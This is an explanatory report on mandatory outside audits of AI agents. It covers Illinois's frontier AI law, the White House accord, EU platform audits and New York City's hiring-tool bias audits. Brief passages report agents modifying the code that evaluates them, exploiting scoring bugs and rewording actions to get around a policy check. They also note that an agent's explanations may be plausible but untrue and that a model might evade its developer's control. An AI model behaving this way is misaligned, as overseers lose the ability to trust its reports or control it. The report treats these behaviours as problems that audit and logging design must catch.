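# Mandatory third-party audits of AI agents in high-risk uses

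## What an outside audit of an AI agent is, and what a mandate adds

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines with little supervision. In an outside audit, someone who neither built nor operates the agent compares evidence about it, or about the company that runs it, with stated criteria and signs an opinion. Some laws and proposals would require these audits for agents in high-risk uses, meaning work such as medicine, payments, power supply or the development of the most capable AI models, in which an agent's error or misconduct can cause serious harm.

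### An agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a patient who takes a daily pill for high blood pressure has run out of refills. She opens a web application instead of calling a doctor's office, and an agent handles her request. The steps below come from Doctronic's proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

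The patient proves her identity through a separate verification service. She photographs the pill bottle, and image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the name on the label. The agent queries Surescripts, a US network for prescription records, to check whether a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers, and if the guidelines support renewal, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription straight to her pharmacy. A case that falls outside the guidelines goes to a physician. The agent is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Utah has had such a pilot since January 2026, and ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an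 official auditor, are reviewing the company's results.

Whether the prescription software counts as an agent depends partly on the definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 leading products, required four properties: autonomy, the ability to break a complex goal into steps, direct action on the outside world, and enough generality to take on new tasks. The prescription software arguably has the first three but lacks generality, since it does one job. That matters little for a law, because a wrong dose does the same harm however general the software is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers a more useful test for auditors. It treats agency as a matter of degree and applies its audit method to any system that holds credentials, uses tools and acts between human reviews. The prescription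 software passes this test, but a program that scores an application and leaves the decision to a person does not.

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, as in the EU's AI Act, is the organisation that puts it to use. Doctronic does both in its Utah proposal. Elsewhere one company may train a language model, another may build an agent on top of it, and a hospital group may run the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" differently, for the firm in the middle that adapts a model. Its main point, which holds under either definition, is that nobody sees the whole system. The developer knows the model's recorded weaknesses but not where it will be used, and the hospital that knows the patients is unaware of those weaknesses.

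### Who checks, and what the check produces

A review of the agent's renewals by Doctronic's own physicians is a first-party check. A test by a hospital group that wants to buy the agent, or by someone the group hires, is a second-party check. A third-party check is done by someone who did not build the system, does not operate it and did not buy it for use. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit regimes across many industries, divides audits in much the same way.

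Other writers define "third party" more narrowly, based on who hires or pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, and calls hired ones "external". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts the developer's contractors in the second-party group. On either definition, an audit firm that Doctronic chose and paid would not be a third party. The wider sense is more useful for comparing laws because it includes auditors regardless of who pays them. In that sense, being a third party does not guarantee an auditor's independence, which is a matter of degree.

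People also use "audit" for several different activities. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that auditing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), evaluation and assurance have become interchangeable terms. These activities produce quite different results, which helps to tell them apart.

| Activity | What it produces | For the prescription agent |
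|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement of what a model or agent can do or tends to do | The share of invented patients on a dangerous drug combination whom the agent referred to a physician |
| Audit | A signed opinion on whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria | An opinion that, from March to June, the agent referred every case its protocol covered, with listed exceptions |
| Certification | An outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate for one version of the agent, which a pharmacy chain asks to see |
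| Continuous monitoring | A running record, with alerts | An alarm when the approval rate jumps overnight |
| Government inspection | An official finding with legal powers behind it | An order to stop renewing a particular drug |

An evaluation can supply evidence for an audit without being one. A member of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and finds it odd that so many papers on AI auditing combine them. The two tasks seem to require different skills. A pharmacologist could invent hard cases for the agent, while someone else weighs the test results, logs and staff interviews and reaches a conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI, describes "third-party assessments" that replicate a developer's tests, try different ones or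 provide expertise. It expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. A company that announces such an assessment may therefore have received useful test results without an audit opinion.

### Two proposals under one name

"External agents should audit AI" can mean that people should do the auditing or that software should. Under the first proposal, an outside auditor, perhaps a firm with clinicians and software engineers, examines the prescription agent and signs an opinion. Under the second, an independent party supplies and runs an auditing agent, which reads the prescription agent's records or gives it test cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that both practices are called "auditing agentic AI". They also say the software version is appealing because it can test controls continuously and on every case instead of a sample. For example, an auditing agent could read every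 renewal each night, while a human team might read 300 closely.

If an AI agent does the auditing, it needs checking too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that practitioners who worked with auditing agents wanted to know whether the test scenarios reflected current attack techniques and how reliably the software detected failures. The paper recommends recording the version of each auditing agent and its prompts, and evaluating the agents periodically alongside the system under audit. Otherwise, a fall in reported failures caused by a change in the auditing agent could be mistaken for an improvement in the system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether humans, simpler AI or other certified agents should do the auditing. The work can also be split, with an auditing agent gathering evidence and a person or firm taking responsibility for the audit opinion.

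### What the auditor examines

An audit of "the AI" could have any of four objects, and a good result for one says little about the others.

The model is the trained system, and the deployed agent is that model together with its instructions, tools and data connections. Even if the model answers examination questions on drug interactions almost perfectly, the agent could still renew the wrong dose because the link to Surescripts returned an old record. The operator's controls cover whether a physician actually reads the referred cases, how soon, and who can switch the agent off. The developer's whole organisation includes how it decides that a new version is safe enough to release and what happens to an employee who objects.

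Published testing mostly covers the model. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 products they studied, although planning, tools, memory and policies also affect whether an agent behaves safely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditing the developer as a company. They argue that a narrower audit can lead people to treat the tested component as the only source of risk, and that it misses models a company uses only internally. They also hold that an audit of a firm building on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too. Even a careful audit of the clinic using the prescription agent therefore leaves a gap if the model's supplier does not allow an audit. Auditing the supplier cannot replace auditing the clinic either, because it would not reveal that nobody watches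 the clinic's referral queue on Sundays.

### Why agents are harder to audit

A pharmacist can judge a chatbot's advice about blood-pressure pills by reading the question and the answer. An agent holds credentials that let it open records and send an order that a pharmacy will fill, so a mistake may take effect before anyone reads it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures are no longer just problems of content, and that an auditor must be able to reconstruct what the system did.

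Whether an agent's action was proper can also depend on the actions before it. Nian and colleagues imagine an office agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent reworded it, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or got around it. Final scores in testing can't show this either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points to agents that modified the code meant to evaluate them or exploited bugs in the scoring. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for the log because, as Reed and colleagues note, the explanation may be plausible but need not be true.

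An agent's behaviour can change after it passes an audit, for example when the supplier updates the model or someone changes a tool or an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that one-time certification is insufficient, and Brundage and colleagues think that parts of an audit's findings could become misleading within days or weeks.

The worst difficulty may be that the operator usually controls the records. Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They show that checking a rule against a log has three possible results: compliance, violation and "undecidable". For example, if the rule is "send no renewal until Surescripts has replied" and the log records the query but has no field for the reply, the result is undecidable,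 however many other events the log contains.

A log can be complete and still be false if someone has altered it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. The second level allows only additions. At the third, each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. The fourth uses digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed is hardly the obstacle, since checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their trial.

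Companies may also have an incentive to monitor their agents less. Reed and colleagues observe that thorough monitoring gives a regulator evidence against the company, while thin monitoring lets the company plead ignorance. If they are right, a law that requires audits but leaves record-keeping to the operator will leave auditors relying on logs that were never designed to provide the information they need.

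### What a mandate has to settle

The case for mandatory audits starts with the company, which knows more about its agent than the public does and gains from a good report. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who judge whether their own systems are safe enough to release while competing on speed and market position, and whose safety staff face pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Careless firms can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less on checks. When outsiders are given access, the developer has substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what is made public. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents they studied and no information on it for 23. They looked only at public material up to the end of 2025, so some of the 23 may have had unannounced tests, but a patient or a hospital could not have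 known about them.

A mandate takes some of these choices away from the company. To do so, it has to settle seven questions, which extend the five design features Raji and colleagues use to compare audit regimes.

1. Trigger: which companies or agents need an audit, and when. The law might name a use, such as prescribing, or a company size, and might call for a fresh audit after a serious incident or a change of model.
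2. Appointment and payment: who picks the auditor and whose money pays the fee. Doctronic could hire a firm itself, or the state could assign one and charge the company a levy.
3. Access: what the auditor may see and whom they may question. Every regime that Raji and colleagues surveyed had some route to confidential information, which outsiders examining AI products have struggled to get.
4. Criteria: the standard against which the auditor judges. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for testing the most advanced models are lacking, which makes results hard to compare.
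5. Opinion: what the auditor must conclude, and with how much confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.
6. Publication: who reads the result, and how much of it. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusion rests on private facts it does not state. That protects trade secrets, and readers have to trust the auditor instead of the evidence.
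7. Consequence: what follows a bad report. It could be a deadline for repairs, a fine, suspension of the agent, or nothing.

The main doubt about a mandate is that it can create false confidence. Raji and colleagues warn that audits against vague standards become rubber stamps, and that even a well-executed audit can serve as cover. Their example is the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The company was also facing legal action over how it had collected people's faces, which the accuracy figure did not address. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of an independent but badly designed audit "well-attested irrelevance". The prescription agent could pass such an audit by referring every case its rules told it to refer. Nonalgorithmic quotes medical researchers on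 this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An auditor who checks only whether the agent followed its rules will find nothing wrong, even if the agent has no access to a patient's latest blood test.

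## Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

Illinois has the first US state law that makes AI developers hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the annual audit takes the act significantly further than the earlier laws of California and New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, with sponsors from both parties. Some industry groups disliked the audit clause, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

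Twelve weeks after Illinois's audit law was signed, six AI companies voluntarily agreed at the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, without first settling who would qualify. The Illinois law sets out most of its terms, but its audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

### Which companies Illinois covers

The audit requirement depends on the computation used in training and the developer's revenue. The Act defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take just under four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ a second. Only "large frontier developers" need an audit. These are companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

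For companies that already qualify, the duty starts on January 1, 2028. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and then have 90 more days, until April 1. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public might not see a first report until late 2028 or later.

The table sets the Act against the seven questions that a mandate has to settle.

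| Question | Illinois's answer |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Once a year, for every large frontier developer |
| Appointment and payment | The developer chooses and pays; neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes |
| Criteria | Section 10 of the Act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework |
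| Opinion | Whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations and an assessment of its internal controls |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receipt |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, if the attorney general sues |

### A standard that the developer mostly writes

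Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it guards unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use. Within those subjects, the company decides nearly all of the content.

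A developer that makes specific promises in its framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises, as an invented case shows. One developer's framework promises to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. The auditor reads the internal records, finds that wide use began two weeks before the test, and reports a deviation, with the company's explanation and a recommendation. The attorney general could seek a penalty, because breaking one's own framework is a violation. Another developer also tests two weeks after wide use begins, but its framework only promises testing "at an appropriate stage", so its auditor may have no deviation to report.

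Illinois's law does put some pressure in the other direction. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so anyone can see if it has removed a promise. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. An auditor could use that part of the report to say that a framework is too vague to test, but this would take courage because the developer chooses the next year's auditor.

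The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly defined that narrowly. The harm has to be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model also has to have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
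- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The dangers of unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control come mainly from agents, so auditors in Illinois will have to consider how a developer manages autonomous behaviour, at least where it could cause a disaster.

The audit does not cover a developer's duty to report incidents, which may be an oversight. Section 15 requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, but the audit covers only Section 10. The auditor would examine the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but would not have to check that the company reported every incident to the state. Yet Section 17, which allows Illinois to accept a federal regime in place of its own, requires that regime to include audits of incident reporting.

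### How independent and how well informed the auditor would be

The bans on financial interests and result-based fees address the most obvious conflicts, but auditors still have an interest in being hired again, and a firm may audit the same developer indefinitely. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could advise a developer on its safety controls one year and audit them the next.

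The Illinois General Assembly could have had the state appoint auditors and charge developers for the audits. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must pay Illinois its share of the cost of administering the Act, but this levy does not fund audits.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. No official body licenses these auditors or keeps a list of acceptable ones. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is much less settled for the safety of frontier models than for company accounts, because the industry's own forum admits that technical standards for testing are lacking.

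The auditor's rights to documents look strong. The developer cannot give the auditor only a censored version of a safety report. It may, however, require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect important secrets, such as details of how to misuse a model, but they also make the auditor's opinion harder to defend if the developer later disputes it and the auditor has few notes.

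The access clause refers to "materials" and gives auditors no express right to interview employees or test a model. An auditor who wanted to ask an engineer why a test was late would have to negotiate that right in the contract or persuade the developer that the Act implies it. This is important for agents because documents may describe a control that does not work in practice.

The Act also does not specify how sure the auditor has to be. An auditor could report "substantially complied" after two weeks of reading or after six months of investigation. The Act does require the report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so readers would have to rely on those descriptions to tell such audits apart.

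Before publishing the report, the developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The law is less clear about what state officials may see. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the clause on access "upon request" also refers to a report with redactions. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. If officials normally get only the redacted report, a company under suspicion will have chosen what to remove from the main evidence.

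A bad report has no automatic effect. The developer gets no deadline for fixing problems, and the state gains no power to suspend a model. The attorney general may sue if the report reveals a violation, but nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum first penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the audit duty and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. Those companies would probably worry more about bad publicity or awkward questions from customers and insurers.

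### The prescription agent under the Illinois law

A patient would learn almost nothing from Illinois's audit about the agent that renews her blood-pressure pills. Doctronic would need an audit only if it trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue. If a company like Doctronic built an agent on a large developer's model, the auditor would examine the large developer. The law would not require anyone to check whether the agent read the latest pharmacy record or whether a physician looked at the referred cases on a Sunday.

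Even a grave failure could fall outside what the Act counts as a risk. An agent that sent slightly wrong doses to thousands of patients over six months would have caused many separate harms, and it would not have built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The same would be largely true of a bank's payment agent that misread instructions and sent money to the wrong accounts.

The law could still help a hospital or bank indirectly. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of the model's developer necessary, and the law could supply the part that covers catastrophic risks. The hospital would need a separate audit, against different criteria, of the agent used on its wards.

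### What California, New York and the EU already require

Illinois borrowed much of its approach from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under those laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, developers generally assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois also requires verification by an outsider, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law" (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

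In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A 2025 draft of SB 53 included an audit requirement starting in 2030, which legislators removed before passing the bill. The final version instead requires companies to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Illinois requires companies to include the same disclosure in their frameworks, in addition to the audit.

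Lawyers disagree about whether these state laws form a common standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Only Illinois requires audits, so there are no audit rules to harmonise yet. Officials in California and New York will be able to read the Illinois audit reports online and compare them with what the same companies disclosed under those states' laws.

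The nearest precedent for this kind of audit is the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. Its Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. There too, the company chooses the auditor, and much of the auditor's work concerns how the company assesses and reduces risks it has identified itself.

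EU lawmakers nevertheless settled several matters that Illinois left open. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and data and answer the auditor's questions. The audit opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After any opinion other than "positive", the platform has one month to say how it will act on each recommendation or why it refuses. The European Commission receives the complete report and can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

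Illinois could adopt most of this without redesigning its system. A ban on recent consulting work, a right to ask questions and a deadline for a written response would each take a sentence or two of legislation.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement on frontier AI after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead.

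The agreement goes by two names. Mascellino (2026) uses its best-known name in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The meeting, the companies and the four main points match, so both names almost certainly refer to the same document.

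Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers. The company adopts internal controls, for example to stop its models from hacking into computer systems. Its own staff monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Outsiders then assess whether the controls work. At the top, an independent board committee reviews the findings and the company's response.

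The agreement had no dates until December 3, 2026, when company leaders met the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays the first report of that meeting, by the news site Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company then committed to:

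| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

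Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that an auditor would use to judge its controls. An auditor hired early could improve those standards by pointing out which ones nobody could check, but one who helps write the standards and then audits against them is partly reviewing their own work. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments covers publishing their findings.

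### The dispute over a voluntary start

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Desai's example, an assessment firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests only what falls within it and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The firm might also have helped to design the controls.

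Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who qualifies would probably bring it business, but Desai's main point still holds. By that account, the accord calls for "auditors or evaluators", so a company could keep its promise by providing test results without an opinion on whether its controls are adequate. The December commitment refers to an "auditor", which sounds more demanding, but the title alone does not define the scope of the work. Illinois's law has gaps but is noticeably stronger on this point because it requires the auditor to have relevant expertise, disclose conflicts and sign a report with prescribed contents.

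The accord's other weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism to uphold it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Duball quotes Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. That race is a particular problem for voluntary audits, because a company that delays a release on its auditor's advice can fall behind competitors that release their models.

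Londono, by contrast, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said after the meeting that "this is a start" and that more could follow. The practical argument for the accord is that the six companies are due to have auditors a full year before Illinois requires any, while Congress has not agreed on an alternative law. Anthropic may have little to arrange because it already gives staff of the evaluator METR continuing access, but a company with no such relationship would have to start one.

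Voluntary audits also let auditors learn which records they need, and let developers find out that their logs lack basic information, before a penalty depends on it. The first audits under the accord could strengthen or weaken the Illinois law, because auditors there must follow "best practices" from 2028 and may well cite those audits as examples. Thorough audits would give Illinois a workable standard that its legislature did not have to write, but if the companies buy short reviews of a few documents, an Illinois auditor could defend a similar review as normal for the profession.

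The accord may have slightly more legal force than its own terms give it. Section 10 of the Illinois Act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. That ban has no separate 2028 start date, so it arguably applies from January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect. A large developer that advertised an independent audit after a friendly, narrow review could face a claim from the Illinois attorney general, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that missed the White House deadline and said nothing about it would face no penalty.

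The accord also morally binds only the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. The Illinois law applies to any company that meets its thresholds, so a company cannot avoid an audit by declining to sign the accord.

### Proposals for federal rules

A federal law could give the whole country one set of audit rules. The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act*, a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Supporters of federal action usually argue that developers sell their models nationally and that federal agencies know far more than a state does about weapons and cyberattacks. A federal law would also spare developers several slightly different audits if more states followed Illinois.

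Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Supporters of state laws also worry about federal preemption, since members of Congress have already tried to override state rules on AI. A weak federal law that displaced the Illinois Act would leave the public with less checking of AI than before.

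The Illinois General Assembly included a substitution rule in case a federal law is passed. A developer may comply with a federal regime instead of the state's if Illinois officials have designated the federal regime as equivalent. To qualify, the federal regime must have incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, address the same catastrophic risks, and require independent third-party audits. A federal law built only on evaluations would not qualify. Neither would the White House accord in its present form, because it requires nothing of anyone. The rule offers no protection if Congress overrides state law, but it does prevent a company from choosing a lighter federal duty in place of Illinois's audit.

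A different proposal would have government license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Government would decide what results it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, and the licensed bodies would work out the tests and inspect developers. Each developer would choose its verifier, while government would supervise the verifiers and could withdraw their licences. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for a version of this under the name "regulatory markets". California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, had a similar design. To encourage developers to take part, its early form would have let them use their certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

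Supporters expect private verifiers to revise their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and to pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models. Licensing would also answer Desai's question about who qualifies. One objection is that verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient, and a government that lacks the expertise to test models may also lack the expertise to notice. The legal defence makes this worse because, if a certificate protects a developer from claims by people its model harms, the developer has a reason to seek the most lenient verifier. An injured person may also be left without compensation because a licensed verifier made a mistake. The state could discourage leniency by readily withdrawing licences, but developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers.

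## New York City's hiring-tool audits: an AI audit mandate in operation

Since July 5, 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. The employer must have a bias audit of the tool that is no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Nobody knows how many there should have been, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

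### What triggers an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its 2023 rule. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

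Suppose two employers use the same résumé-scoring tool, and each gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decision. The first gives an interview and a work sample 30% each, so the score is the heaviest criterion and the employer needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the work sample 20%, so the score only ties with the interview and the employer doesn't need an audit. Applicants don't see the weights and have no formal way to challenge an employer's view of its own process.

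The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, although a vendor usually builds the tool and holds much of the data. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

The employer hires the auditor, who must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material financial interest in either. It does not require a licence or any particular training.

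### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool advances, then divides that by the share for the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
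| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |

The auditor makes the same calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might be violating anti-discrimination law.

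For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit shows a ratio of 1.00 for both groups, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20.

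### What the compliance study found

Wright and colleagues drew their 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers for corrections, which turned up two more audit reports.

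Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The 5% may be too high for employers of this kind, because the list included companies whose audits the team had already found in a pilot search. The figure for notices may be too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, as the law allows.

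An employer with no published audit had not necessarily broken the law. It might not have used an automated hiring tool, or it might have correctly concluded that its tool fell outside the law's definition. Or it might have been unaware of the law, been looking for an auditor, posted the report where nobody could find it, or hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

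Some employers seemed confused about the law, or seemed to want to comply with it while denying that it applied to them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law.

### Why the published results looked so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

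Not publishing an audit can make financial sense. A low ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for someone suing it for discrimination, and the law gives no protection to companies that publish. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories. It did not reply when the researchers asked about the removal, and it may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

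Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single low ratio among dozens is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

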